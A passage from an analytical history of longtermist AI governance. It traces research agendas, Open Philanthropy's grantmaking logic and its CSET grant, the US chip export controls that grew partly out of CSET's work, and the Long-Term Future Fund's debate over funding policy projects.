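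The next step would have been to find out those facts. *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (Dafoe, August 2018) listed many of them as questions. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but he asked whether this was robust and cited an economic model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Most of Bostrom's case against openness rested on the danger of a close race, so whether close races are more dangerous was central to his argument and still an open question at his own institute.

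Dafoe divided the field into three clusters and compared them to building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems may be able to do, when, and how safely, much as a builder would study the price and strength of steel. Research on AI politics covers the conflicting interests of those involved, like those of the city's residents and developers. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan, and covers which institutions people would build if they could cooperate.

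Dafoe deliberately set no priorities among the questions. He wrote that he could advise individuals, but that the field as a whole needed a vast range of work and newcomers might start with whatever interested them most. This was reasonable advice for attracting academics from many disciplines to a field that GovAI's 2018 annual report described as "in its infancy", but it gave little help to a funder choosing between intermediate goals. Dafoe also suggested that questions are more tractable if researchers can tackle them in isolation, whereas Flynn had argued that the most important ones could not be separated in this way.

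### Research as a way to build a field

Two years later, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (Dafoe 2020) gave a different account of what the research was for. Under what Dafoe called the product model, research is valuable because it produces written answers to specific questions, as vaccine research produces a vaccine. Under the field-building model, it is valuable mostly because the people involved gain expertise, credibility and contacts, and can advise well when somebody has to make an important decision. Dafoe guessed that about 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written product, and that the figure for AI safety research was lower but still above half.

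Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He considered any attempt to solve this problem many years in advance "almost guaranteed to fail", but thought that trying would still teach people a great deal. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the danger of an arms race. But when governments tried to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on espionage, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. No one could have planned for these in 1913, so Dafoe wanted experts who could adapt to events and had access to those in power.

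If Dafoe was right, the lack of agreed policies by 2020 was not a great failure. But his essay also undermines part of Flynn's argument that the field should hold off until the strategic picture was clear, because Dafoe expected the most important details to become clear only when the decisions were imminent. The field-building model also makes failure hard to detect, since a group can gain expertise for years without anyone learning whether its advice is good. Dafoe gave no calculation for the 80 percent.

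He also urged longtermists to study more kinds of future. Besides a world with a single superintelligent system, he wanted them to consider one with many interacting AI systems, and one in which AI changes society gradually, as electricity did. He admitted that this made it harder to set priorities.

A statement that Oxford wrote for a national assessment of university research gives his model some support. *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* listed both the openness article and the desiderata paper among the research behind the university's influence, but it did not trace a policy change to either. It mostly credited testimony and direct contact. Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI gave evidence to a House of Commons committee, which then recommended a standing commission on AI. Bostrom testified in October 2017 to a House of Lords committee, which then recommended more funding for doctoral places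 in AI. Universities have an incentive to claim influence in such statements, so the committees might well have reached the same conclusions without this testimony. The second recommendation is also an odd one to claim credit for, because Flynn had listed government spending on AI research among the questions that nobody could yet answer.

### Muehlhauser's verdict

In July 2021, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, posted *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* under the forum name lukeprog (2021). He had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field and found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They also disagreed on more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower progress would lower existential risk from AI. He thought there might be even less agreement than a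 few years earlier, perhaps because the field now had more veterans and so more views.

Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to improve strategic clarity through research. He judged that some recent work had helped a little, but not enough to show which goals were robustly good. He listed the lack of clarity as one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking. He did not consider consensus essential, since Open Philanthropy could act on a goal that others disputed, but he thought the disagreement reflected real uncertainty that was hard to resolve.

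This is one person's impression, but few people were better placed to form one. The research he had found most informative since 2015 included OpenAI's studies of how AI systems improve with more computing power and data, Open Philanthropy's reports on when transformative AI might arrive, CSET's work on semiconductor supply chains, and a book by Robin Hanson about a future economy of emulated human minds. He did not list the desiderata paper, the openness article or Dafoe's agenda. Apart from Hanson's book and some of the forecasting reports, most of the list is fairly well-defined empirical work, of the kind that Flynn's reviewers had hoped ordinary specialists could do.

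### Hilton's objection

The next day Sam Hilton, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, replied under the name weeatquince. Muehlhauser had warned that research on intermediate goals was very hard and that several people had tried it, but Hilton's impression was that almost nobody was doing it and that it was reasonably tractable.

Hilton gave three reasons. First, the published work showed little sign of a serious attempt. Hilton would have expected lists of plausible goals, consensus-building exercises, scenario planning and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. Planners in forestry, technology policy and risk management use these kinds of tools. Second, when Hilton asked researchers at GovAI, CSET and similar places about gaps in the field, they repeatedly said that policy research was not happening or was another organisation's job.

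The third reason was that Hilton had found it fairly easy to identify helpful goals. One was to equip the people with influence over AI to make good decisions at a critical time. More specific policies followed, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy software and AI. Hilton would have been surprised if longtermists disagreed with these.

Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was happening at any one time. But he wrote that a fair amount had been done privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to convince people who were not already sympathetic to its conclusions. He said there was also no consensus on making governments better at AI policy in general, though some objectors thought this would make little difference rather than do harm. Hilton was glad to learn that the work existed, but was still surprised by the lack of progress and asked for more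 of the work to be public.

Muehlhauser's last point separates doubt about whether a policy would help or harm from doubt about whether it would matter much. It is hard to see how clear responsibility for military software could make a catastrophe more likely, so Hilton's policy is probably beneficial, but its effect may be small. A small benefit is a good reason for a funder with a high bar to decline a grant, but a poor reason to warn others against supporting the policy. Hilton's broader goal of improving the government's understanding of AI is less safe than it looks, because a government that understands AI better might also race more effectively. Still, the exchange suggests that part of what the field described as uncertainty about good and harm was doubt about importance.

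### Why progress was slow

In 2022 another researcher, Matthijs Maas, published a series of forum posts on strategic clarity. He judged that the existing work was rich but had not led to much more consensus. He also questioned whether the field needed consensus, since it might manage with strategic coherence, in which groups pursue different plans without badly damaging one another's. To make this easier, he set out to map the main perspectives and the assumptions, historical analogies and goals of each. Coherence requires less than consensus, but it is still difficult to achieve when one group wants to slow AI down and another wants to speed it up.

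The questions were hard. Bostrom spent fourteen dense pages analysing openness, and his answer still depended on several unknown facts. But some parts were much easier, and he reached a view on sharing safety methods in a few sentences. Difficulty alone doesn't explain why so few of these easier parts became policy proposals.

A shortage of people probably explains some of it. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described his group as "almost a dozen" people. In 2020, GovAI's nine core researchers and 21 affiliates and collaborators produced two major reports and 15 academic publications on a subject that ranged from nuclear deterrence to economics. More researchers could have answered more of the narrow questions, but they might still have disagreed on the broad ones if Muehlhauser was right that more veterans had brought more views.

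Private circulation made matters worse. Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI governance*, covered by his own estimate at most about 70 percent of the work on many questions, because much of the important work was unpublished. Hilton therefore could not tell a neglected question from one that several people had already tried and failed to answer. Unpublished work also gets no criticism from outsiders, which a circle of friends and colleagues particularly needs. Publication alone did not solve the problem, since the debate about openness continued even though Bostrom's article was public.

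Hilton's complaint about method is harder to assess, because Muehlhauser did not say which methods the private work had used. Scenario exercises could have helped researchers identify goals worth pursuing across many possible futures, though not predict which future was coming. They were also easy enough to try. Researchers did not survey the field's views on a long list of intermediate goals until 2022. Maas's review found more organised literature on the problem than on concrete proposals, so the field had also had few chances to learn from criticism of published proposals, which klevanoff had wanted it to do.

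The broadest questions probably went unanswered because analysis could not have settled them at the time. In 2017 Bostrom did not know whether computing power or ideas would be the bottleneck in AI development. OpenAI's later studies, which Muehlhauser found very informative, provided evidence on this by showing how much large models gain from more computing power. Researchers could do those studies only because they had large models to measure. Muehlhauser expected some clarity to come from "just seeing how things play out in the world".

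That gives a narrower case for waiting than Flynn's. Research can answer a well-defined question, such as which countries control the supply of advanced chips, within a few years, and it makes sense to wait for the answer before proposing a policy that depends on it. But if the answer will only become clear as events unfold, a group that waits to act won't learn it any sooner than anyone else.

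## Open Philanthropy's grants, 2015–2021

Open Philanthropy had to decide every year which AI projects to fund, whether or not researchers had settled these questions. In 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be one of the organization's major priorities, and warned that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good".

His main worry about policy work was premature regulation. He thought regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive, because it could slow down systems that posed few risks and did a lot of good, or drive research underground or abroad. He also thought a funder like Open Philanthropy might cause such regulation by accident, because paying people to think and talk about the misuse of AI would give them an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible. That attention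 could lead to exaggerated press coverage and then bad laws, and AI researchers who opposed those laws might become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

Karnofsky was still interested in supporting institutions that could publicly analyse whether and when governments should step in, even if for the foreseeable future they only argued against it, because media attention had already made premature regulation a real possibility. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an investigation from about 2015 with the same main title, contains similar reasoning. The funder considered it premature to advocate regulation, but guessed that supporting the field would make bad regulation less likely, since governments might regulate AI anyway and would do it better if more careful thought had gone into it. Klevanoff later used much the same argument against Flynn,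 but as a reason to start making proposals, whereas Open Philanthropy had used it as a reason to fund analysis.

In 2016, Karnofsky thought regulation was probably bad for the time being, largely because existing AI systems were not very dangerous. That reason would weaken as the systems improved. By 2020, the stated reason for caution had changed. In Open Philanthropy's post on its AI governance grants, Muehlhauser wrote that he and his colleagues could not tell whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe more or less likely, or whether faster AI development would.

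### A price for possible harm

Muehlhauser showed in a footnote how this uncertainty affects a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, so each unit costs $25,000. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, and the chance of achieving nothing falls to 40 percent, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

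Open Philanthropy compared each grant with other uses of the money, and tried to fund only those above a certain benefit per dollar. Muehlhauser gave no threshold for grants aimed at the long-term future, because the funder was still working it out. If the threshold were $40,000 a unit, the $1 million could buy 25 units elsewhere, compared with 20 from the risky grant. Open Philanthropy should then turn down the grant, even though it expects the grant to do more good than harm.

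The table extends the example to other probabilities of harm. The chance of success stays at 40 percent throughout.

| Chance of 100 units of harm | Expected value in units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| 10% | 30 | about $33,000 |
| 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| 30% | 10 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 0 | no expected benefit at any price |

The grant's value falls to zero when the chance of harm reaches 40 percent, the same as the chance of success. It falls below the invented threshold of $40,000 once the chance of harm exceeds 15 percent. Between 15 and 40 percent, a donor with fewer good alternatives would still be right to fund it.

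The same numbers help explain why Open Philanthropy wanted to fund research on which goals were good. A study that could identify the harmful cases in advance would let the funder cancel the grant in those cases. That would raise the expected value from 20 units to 40 and save $1 million one time in five. By 2021, as Muehlhauser admitted, the strategy research had not come close to identifying harmful cases this reliably.

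His example assumes that the harm is no larger than the benefit. *Counterproductive Altruism* (Kokotajlo and Oprea, 2020), which Muehlhauser cited, gives reasons to doubt such assumptions. Effective altruists commonly believe that the best projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones, and the paper argues that the evidence for this belief also suggests that the worst projects do orders of magnitude more harm than ordinary failures. One reason is crowding out. When someone takes on a project that could do enormous good and fails, a more competent person who would have succeeded may have stayed away, and the loss is then as large as the success would have been. Another reason is that a project's effect often depends on many factors multiplied together, so effects vary enormously in size.

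If the possible harm in Muehlhauser's example were 1,000 units, a 4 percent chance of it would cancel the expected benefit of 40 units. Kokotajlo and Oprea concluded that a class of projects could be harmful on balance even if almost every project in it did good.

This strengthens the case for caution but makes the spending rule harder to apply. A funder would have to estimate small probabilities of unprecedented disasters, and equally small probabilities of spectacular successes that might cancel them out. The argument from multiplication also needs some factor that can turn negative, since otherwise it only shows that good projects differ in how much good they do. The paper also gives a reason to get involved, because preventing somebody else's disastrous project would be one of the best things an altruist could do. In politics, the people best able to stop a disastrous law are usually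 those already in the debate.

### What the funder bought instead

Rather than picking policies, Open Philanthropy concentrated on work of four kinds:

- research on how AI might develop and which intermediate goals would help, for example at GovAI
- research and advocacy for the few goals it already thought were good, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system is safe
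- field-building, through scholarships, career advice and new institutions
- training and advice for governments and companies, for example through the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that ran seminars on AI for congressional staff

Open Philanthropy had no objection in principle to advocacy when it was confident of the goal, but there were few such goals. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to advocate because his expectations about their long-run effects were still changing a great deal.

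He listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 that had at least something to do with AI governance, 17 of them in 2020 alone, and guessed that 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to that purpose. Many of the recipients were well-established American foreign-policy and security institutions. The Center for a New American Security received four grants and the Wilson Center three, and Open Philanthropy also funded work at RAND, Stanford's centre for international security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, was one of the few recipients known for public campaigns.

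### Three bottlenecks and a future "crunch time"

In a July 2021 essay, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as quickly as it wanted, which he blamed on three bottlenecks.

One problem was a shortage of people who prioritized the long-term future. Surveys suggested that about 40 percent of some 6,500 active effective altruists did, or about 2,600 people. Muehlhauser estimated that there were "a few thousand" worldwide, and far fewer had the skills for AI governance. Most of his grants therefore went to people who, as far as he knew, did not share the longtermist outlook and might never have heard of it.

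The shortage of longtermists would have mattered less if he had known which intermediate goals to pursue, since he could then have funded anyone pursuing them effectively, whatever their reasons. This lack of strategic clarity was his second bottleneck. Research might have helped him choose between goals, but the third bottleneck was the difficulty of defining a useful project for researchers who were not thinking about the long-term future. People approach a question differently depending on the outcomes they care about, so this research also tended to require longtermists.

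Muehlhauser advised longtermists to prepare for a possible "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most for transformative AI. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years. He expected that officials in the United States, China and a few other countries would make many of the decisions, along with technology companies with very large computing resources and perhaps a few semiconductor firms. He suggested that longtermists spend years building credibility in these governments and companies, so that they could act when there was more clarity. Open Philanthropy had set up a Technology Policy Fellowship for people who wanted to try this in the United States.

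This resembles Flynn's advice from 2017, except that Muehlhauser recommended that most people who wanted to do strategy research first gain experience in government or at a leading AI laboratory, ideally both. That was closer to Ryan Carey's view that people learn how institutions work by joining them. The plan's obvious weakness was its timing. Someone who started in 2021 would have had only four years before the earliest likely start of crunch time, too little to become a senior official through a career of "dedicated service", so the plan worked best for people who already had the credentials.

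### The grant that founded CSET

Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to support such people two years earlier. According to its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019), Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a think tank that would give governments and the media nonpartisan technical analysis of new technologies and security, starting with AI. Jason Matheny, its first director, had run the US intelligence community's research agency and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. The founding team included former officials from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy.

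Open Philanthropy expected governments to face growing demands for action on AI, and thought the results would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019. Good advice seemed useful in nearly any case. Open Philanthropy could fund it without knowing whether the right policy would be strict regulation or none, because informed officials could work that out when the time came. The grant also built up a group of credible experts who would still be available later.

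But Open Philanthropy recognised that good information helps only if the people who receive it have the right goals. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials often focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make these dangers much worse. The grant was therefore partly an attempt to change what officials worried about.

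Open Philanthropy also published its reservations. It wrote that useful advice might not yet be possible, and that CSET, by drawing attention to AI and security, might cause the premature regulation Karnofsky had feared, although it trusted CSET to communicate carefully. Much of that trust depended on Matheny, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support if he left. It recommended another $8 million in January 2021, while he was still in charge. He then left for a post in the Biden administration, but the support continued. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) records a further $38.92 million over three years, which brought the total to about $102 million. By then, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports.

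### From chip research to export controls

CSET began advising the government at once. On 10 January 2019, in *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, it told the Commerce Department, which was considering limits on AI exports, that national and global security would face substantial risks if democratic nations lost their lead.

A year later, Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had urged the field to hold off from most policy action, proposed export controls on chipmaking equipment in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Much of the brief argues against other controls. Flynn wrote that restricting general-purpose AI software would fail because companies give it away on the internet, and that it would drive researchers and investment out of the United States. By contrast, firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 94 percent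 of the market for chipmaking equipment, and a single firm made the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips, at $116 million each. A country that could not buy such equipment would have great difficulty copying, stealing or smuggling it.

Flynn thought broader controls on AI chips themselves would backfire at that stage. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China used processors of its own design, and the machine became the fastest in the world. Flynn therefore thought equipment controls had to come first, so that China could not make its own chips when it was barred from buying them. Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that if the three countries refused to sell such equipment, China would have almost no chance of building or running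 advanced chip factories in the coming years.

In 2020 Muehlhauser listed Saif Khan's supply-chain analysis among the work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI, though only very slightly, and with some doubt about whether the effect was positive. But the research dealt mostly with whether controls would work, and much less with whether holding China back would make the arrival of transformative AI safer. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* addressed that second question briefly, arguing that democracies in control of advanced chips could ensure that people developed and used the technology "safely and ethically". This assumes that democracies would use their control for that purpose.

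The ideas reached the White House largely because people who had worked on them took jobs in the Biden administration. *CSET Publishes AI Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration* (Hannas, Flagg and colleagues, 2020) set out proposals for whoever won that year's election, and Tarun Chhabra, Khan and Flynn were among its eleven contributors. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes what happened next. By 2021, Chhabra, Khan, Matheny and Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar, had joined the administration. Members of the team were told as early as the transition to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. They extended the plan to AI chips and used the foreign direct product rule, which let the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology. Several former officials named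 Chhabra as a key architect of the controls, and Khan helped design them.

The administration announced the export controls on 7 October 2022. They restricted sales to China of high-performance chips, especially those for AI, and of the equipment to make them, and officials would normally refuse a licence. Ambrose (2022) reported in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* that the controls also barred Americans from supporting certain chipmaking work in China.

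CSET was clearly one of several sources of this policy. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei and to China's leading chipmaker, and had pressed the Dutch government to block exports of the best chipmaking equipment. The National Security Commission recommended controls in 2021. Chris McGuire, who led research there and later worked on the controls under Biden, said that his team had noticed the weak point in the supply chain and that Trump's officials had shown how to exploit it. The commission overlapped with CSET, since Matheny belonged to both, but it gave the idea a second route into government. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed the plan, and China's military exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 made officials more willing to act. Some kind of control on chips would probably have come without CSET, though its research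 and alumni may have made it come sooner and cover more.

The final policy also departed from Flynn's advice. He had wanted equipment controls first, with AI chips left mostly alone until those controls were in place. The 2022 rules covered both at once and took effect before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. Both governments agreed in January 2023, but to weaker restrictions than the American ones.

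### The dispute over the controls

There is good evidence that China lacks computing power. In January 2026, Alan Estevez, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, called this one of China's key constraints in AI, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026). A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing described Nvidia's previous-generation H200 chip as six times better than the best chip available to China, which did not plan to match it for another two years. In June 2025, the US Commerce Secretary told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than it needed. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argued that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could not catch up with Nvidia.

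Estevez and McGuire were defending their own work, but the figures are hard to dismiss. A shortage of good domestic chips would matter little if Chinese companies could buy as many foreign ones as they liked, and they did continue to buy a lot. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China that complied with the 2022 rules, and sold them until the US government tightened the rules in 2023. Its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its sales fell from 21 percent to 13 percent.

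Smuggling has also weakened the controls. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes how three people reportedly set up a company called Luxuriate Your Life, bought $390 million worth of servers containing banned Nvidia chips, and moved them to Malaysia. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the controls with CoCom, the system the United States and its allies used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list of restricted goods kept growing, which made enforcement harder and tempted members to defect, and the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The American rules on chips have grown in the same way. By its last days in office, the Biden administration had produced a rule of more than 200 pages on worldwide AI chip sales, which the Trump administration soon rescinded.

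Critics also argue that the controls helped Chinese manufacturers by removing their competition. Nvidia claimed in 2025 that the controls had "enriched Huawei" without any benefit. Nvidia stood to lose sales, but its claim was close to Flynn's own warning about controlling chips too early. Using 2025 data, CSET found that Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment were steadily gaining market share in several kinds of tools. The controls probably contributed by giving Chinese factories a strong reason to buy local machines. But the Chinese government was already spending tens of billions of dollars on its chip industry before 2022, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

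American policy has changed too much for a clean test. In August 2025 the Trump administration reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) attributes Washington's move towards détente to fear of China's restrictions on rare-earth minerals. A new president weakened the controls within three years, which counts against the view that early policies are hard to undo. Some of their consequences may last longer, because China responded to American restrictions by limiting mineral exports and learned that this was effective.

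For a longtermist, this leaves open whether the controls were a good idea. A lead over China could reduce the risk of catastrophe by giving American developers time for safety work, as Bostrom's analysis of openness suggests. It might also weaken one of Open Philanthropy's worries about regulation, because strict American rules are less likely to give the lead to another country if that country is short of chips. But it doesn't slow the competition among American companies, any of which may still cut corners to beat the others. Buchanan himself said in late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that leadership in computing power gives the United States time but not safety.

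The controls may also have intensified the arms race. Weeks before they were introduced, Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in technologies such as semiconductors. One analyst called the controls an act of war. The policy looks much like the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would temper. Rivalry was already growing in 2019 for many other reasons, and nobody has measured how much the controls added to it. Four years after their introduction, the controls have fairly clearly limited China's computing power, but their effect on existential risk could still be either good or bad.

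### Influence and open advocacy

Open Philanthropy was cautious about committing itself to particular policies and stirring up public attention, but much less cautious about seeking influence. In the 2020 post, Muehlhauser included "practice and influence" in the work he wanted to support, meaning work to improve the odds that governments and companies would carry out good ideas. He opened the post with an example from 1991, when two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. One foundation's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Ash Carter, one of the researchers, then helped draft the law under which the United States paid to dismantle more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser hoped to fund something as effective one day. CSET's part in the export controls followed much the same course.

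A funder can sensibly treat expert advice differently from a campaign. An adviser can change their mind in the next memo, which is much easier than reversing a campaign. Advisers also attract less press coverage, which Karnofsky expected to be the main way a funder would do harm. Much of CSET's early advice, like Flynn's case against software controls, aimed to prevent bad policies.

However, advice that officials follow has the same consequences as a successful campaign, and fewer people get to object beforehand. A public campaign for chip controls in 2020 would have drawn opposition, and longtermists might have argued about an arms race while the plan was still a proposal. Nvidia, the company with the most to lose, was caught off guard in 2022.

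The quieter approach later led to accusations of secrecy. In October 2023, Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and called this influence covert. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked for the government, though a law provides for such arrangements and the government reimbursed the cost. "Covert" is too strong for CSET, because Muehlhauser (2019) announced its funding on launch day in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, and the grant page set out the reasons and the risks. It is also unclear how much credit or blame Open Philanthropy deserves for the controls. The Wire China's long account of their origins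 does not mention the funder.

The spending rule did not settle whether to fund an organisation that gives policy advice. If a group asks for money to campaign for licensing large training runs, a funder can consider whether licensing them would be good. CSET asked for money to give good advice, and in 2019 nobody could have said whether that advice would do more good than harm, because most of it did not yet exist. Open Philanthropy judged the advisers instead, which favoured applicants with a record like Matheny's.

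## The Long-Term Future Fund's higher bar for policy projects

Applicants without a record like Matheny's had fewer places to ask for money. One was the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects. Beckstead had once chosen its grants alone, but by 2021 a small team chaired by Asya Bergal ran the fund. Its report *May 2021* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2021) lists 27 grants since the previous November, totaling about $1.65 million.

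In August 2022 Sam Hilton, who had argued with Muehlhauser a year earlier about how hard it was to find good policies, complained that hardly any of this money went to people trying to influence governments. Three of the fund's managers replied in detail to the complaint, *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (weeatquince, 2022).

### Hilton's evidence

The fund invited applications for policy work, but its public reports listed only one grant for influencing policy. In 2019, it gave Hilton $62,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a British parliamentary group that Hilton already ran. This was the largest of the fund's 15 grants in that round. Habryka (2019) justified it in a few lines, writing that many members of Parliament had engaged with the group and found its contributions valuable. When Hilton asked, the fund said it had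 made at least one more policy grant without writing it up.

Hilton also knew of five applicants whom the fund had turned down: someone at an established think tank, three groups that wanted to start organisations like think tanks, and a group planning a mass campaign. All had seemed competent to Hilton, and one later got money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Several applicants reported puzzling feedback: that the fund saw serious risks but could not say what they were, that an anonymous person had vetoed the grant, or that the project might succeed and then be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it. Fund staff had told Hilton that they applied a higher bar to policy work than to other grants.

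Hilton called this evidence circumstantial, and had a stake in the matter as a past grantee and applicant. Five acquaintances are not a representative sample, and nobody in the discussion gave the total number of policy applications. The public reports also undercounted the fund's support. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, said nearly all policy applicants asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants, so it often referred good applicants to private donors.

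Hilton suspected that funders considered the risks of paying for a project but not the risks of refusing. Money can make a project safer, for example by paying for a good communications person. Some projects reduce the risks of other people's work, such as those that help academics deal with policymakers. Delay can also mean missing a rare opportunity, like the interest in pandemic policy during COVID. Hilton also feared that a higher bar for action than for research would produce a movement that only ever did research.

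Funders and policy people also seemed to disagree about how to keep a project safe. In Hilton's experience, funders looked for someone very senior whom they already knew well. Policy people worried more about the choice of project and the plan for managing its risks. They pointed out that senior people often bring political baggage, while junior people attract little attention.

### Research and contact with policymakers

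Bergal confirmed much of this in her reply to weeatquince. She wrote that the fund regularly paid for policy research, including work at GovAI and by individual doctoral students, but that she had a much higher bar for projects that interacted with policymakers. She could think of three such grants in the past year, two of them for new projects. She endorsed the higher bar but was not speaking for the other managers.

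She also confirmed that she favoured experienced applicants, that the fund had sometimes rejected projects because of information from people it would not name, and that it was stricter with organisations because they tend to survive even if a funder loses faith in them. On borderline policy grants she relied heavily on advice from others who worked in policy, partly because a badly run project could harm everyone else's, which gave them a legitimate interest in the decision.

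Muehlhauser added briefly that he broadly disagreed with Hilton and agreed with Bergal. Hilton replied, correctly, that the two posts described what the fund did in much the same way. The posts differ on whether the policy was wise.

Bergal's distinction is close to the one Jade Leung had wanted in Flynn's 2017 essay. It applies the higher bar where mistakes are harder to reverse, but it also makes researchers less able to get the outside criticism that klevanoff had valued.

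### The harms Bergal feared

Bergal listed four ways contact with policymakers could do damage. Ian David Moss, who had dealt with several effective altruist funders, answered each of them. He accepted that all four risks were real but thought funders overrated them, especially for new projects.

A project might do harm by getting a bad policy adopted. Moss thought this unlikely, because lobbyists, officials, journalists and think tanks all try to change a proposal, and hardly anything passes without support from many of them. The process waters down good ideas, but it also stops bad ones and exposes longtermists' proposals to people with other interests. Bergal agreed that this harm was very unlikely for most grants and noted that it was most likely with projects unusually good at getting things done.

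Moss's argument works better for legislation than for decisions inside the executive. Two months later, the US government introduced its chip export controls with much less outside scrutiny than a bill would have received. Bergal's point also creates a problem for her preference for experienced applicants. They are less likely to embarrass anyone, but if they choose the wrong policy, they are more likely to get it adopted.

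One risk was that a project might make concern for the long-term future partisan, with one political party taking it up and the other opposing it. Moss thought that election campaigns were much more likely to have this effect than ordinary policy work, and that even a prominent recent campaign had not had it. Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to make the issue partisan.

Policy projects might lead policymakers to conclude that people who care about the long-term future are unrealistic, incompetent or unpleasant to work with. Moss thought funders could easily avoid this, because someone with those faults would make little progress and so do little harm. Longtermism also had credible allies, including several billionaires, who would influence its reputation more than any small project could. Bergal was less convinced. In her experience, people who want to talk to policymakers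 often get somebody's attention, and that person forms an opinion of them whether or not the policy advances.

Bergal has the better argument. Although passing a law is hard, a group can get a meeting fairly easily, and one bad meeting can put off an official whose help the next group needs. Moss's confidence in billionaires also proved misplaced when FTX collapsed that November. Still, one official's poor opinion does much less harm than a bad law, and it would take many such meetings to damage the whole field.

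One concern was that an early project might discourage better ones. Moss did not think this problem was specific to policy, because governments have many points of access and hear from so many people that one more group would leave plenty of room for others. Bergal agreed that it was not specific to policy but said she had seen it affect other effective altruist projects. She thought other longtermists would assume somebody was already doing the work, or would feel awkward about competing. In October a reader facing a similar choice in Australia asked her for concrete examples, but the thread contains no answer.

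Kokotajlo and Oprea had described this crowding out, and it was plausible in a field where most people knew one another. But it is only harmful if the later project would have been better. When a funder has no stronger applicant in view, the alternative to a mediocre project may be no project.

Moss also criticized funders more generally. At the three or more whose processes Moss knew, staff did not usually spell out how a policy project might do harm, estimate the probabilities and compare the expected harm with the benefits. They formed an overall impression instead, and almost never asked who would get a policymaker's attention if their applicant did not. Bergal would have liked to quantify the risks of every application but did not have the time. She preferred to use the time she had on projects with an unusually large potential benefit, and Moss accepted that this was reasonable for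 a small fund.

### Flynn's campaign for Congress

Moss had in mind Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. The run made Flynn probably the most prominent effective altruist to have sought office. He campaigned as an expert on pandemics, not AI. His manager said in Willamette Week's *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022) that Flynn would help ensure the country never went through another pandemic like COVID.

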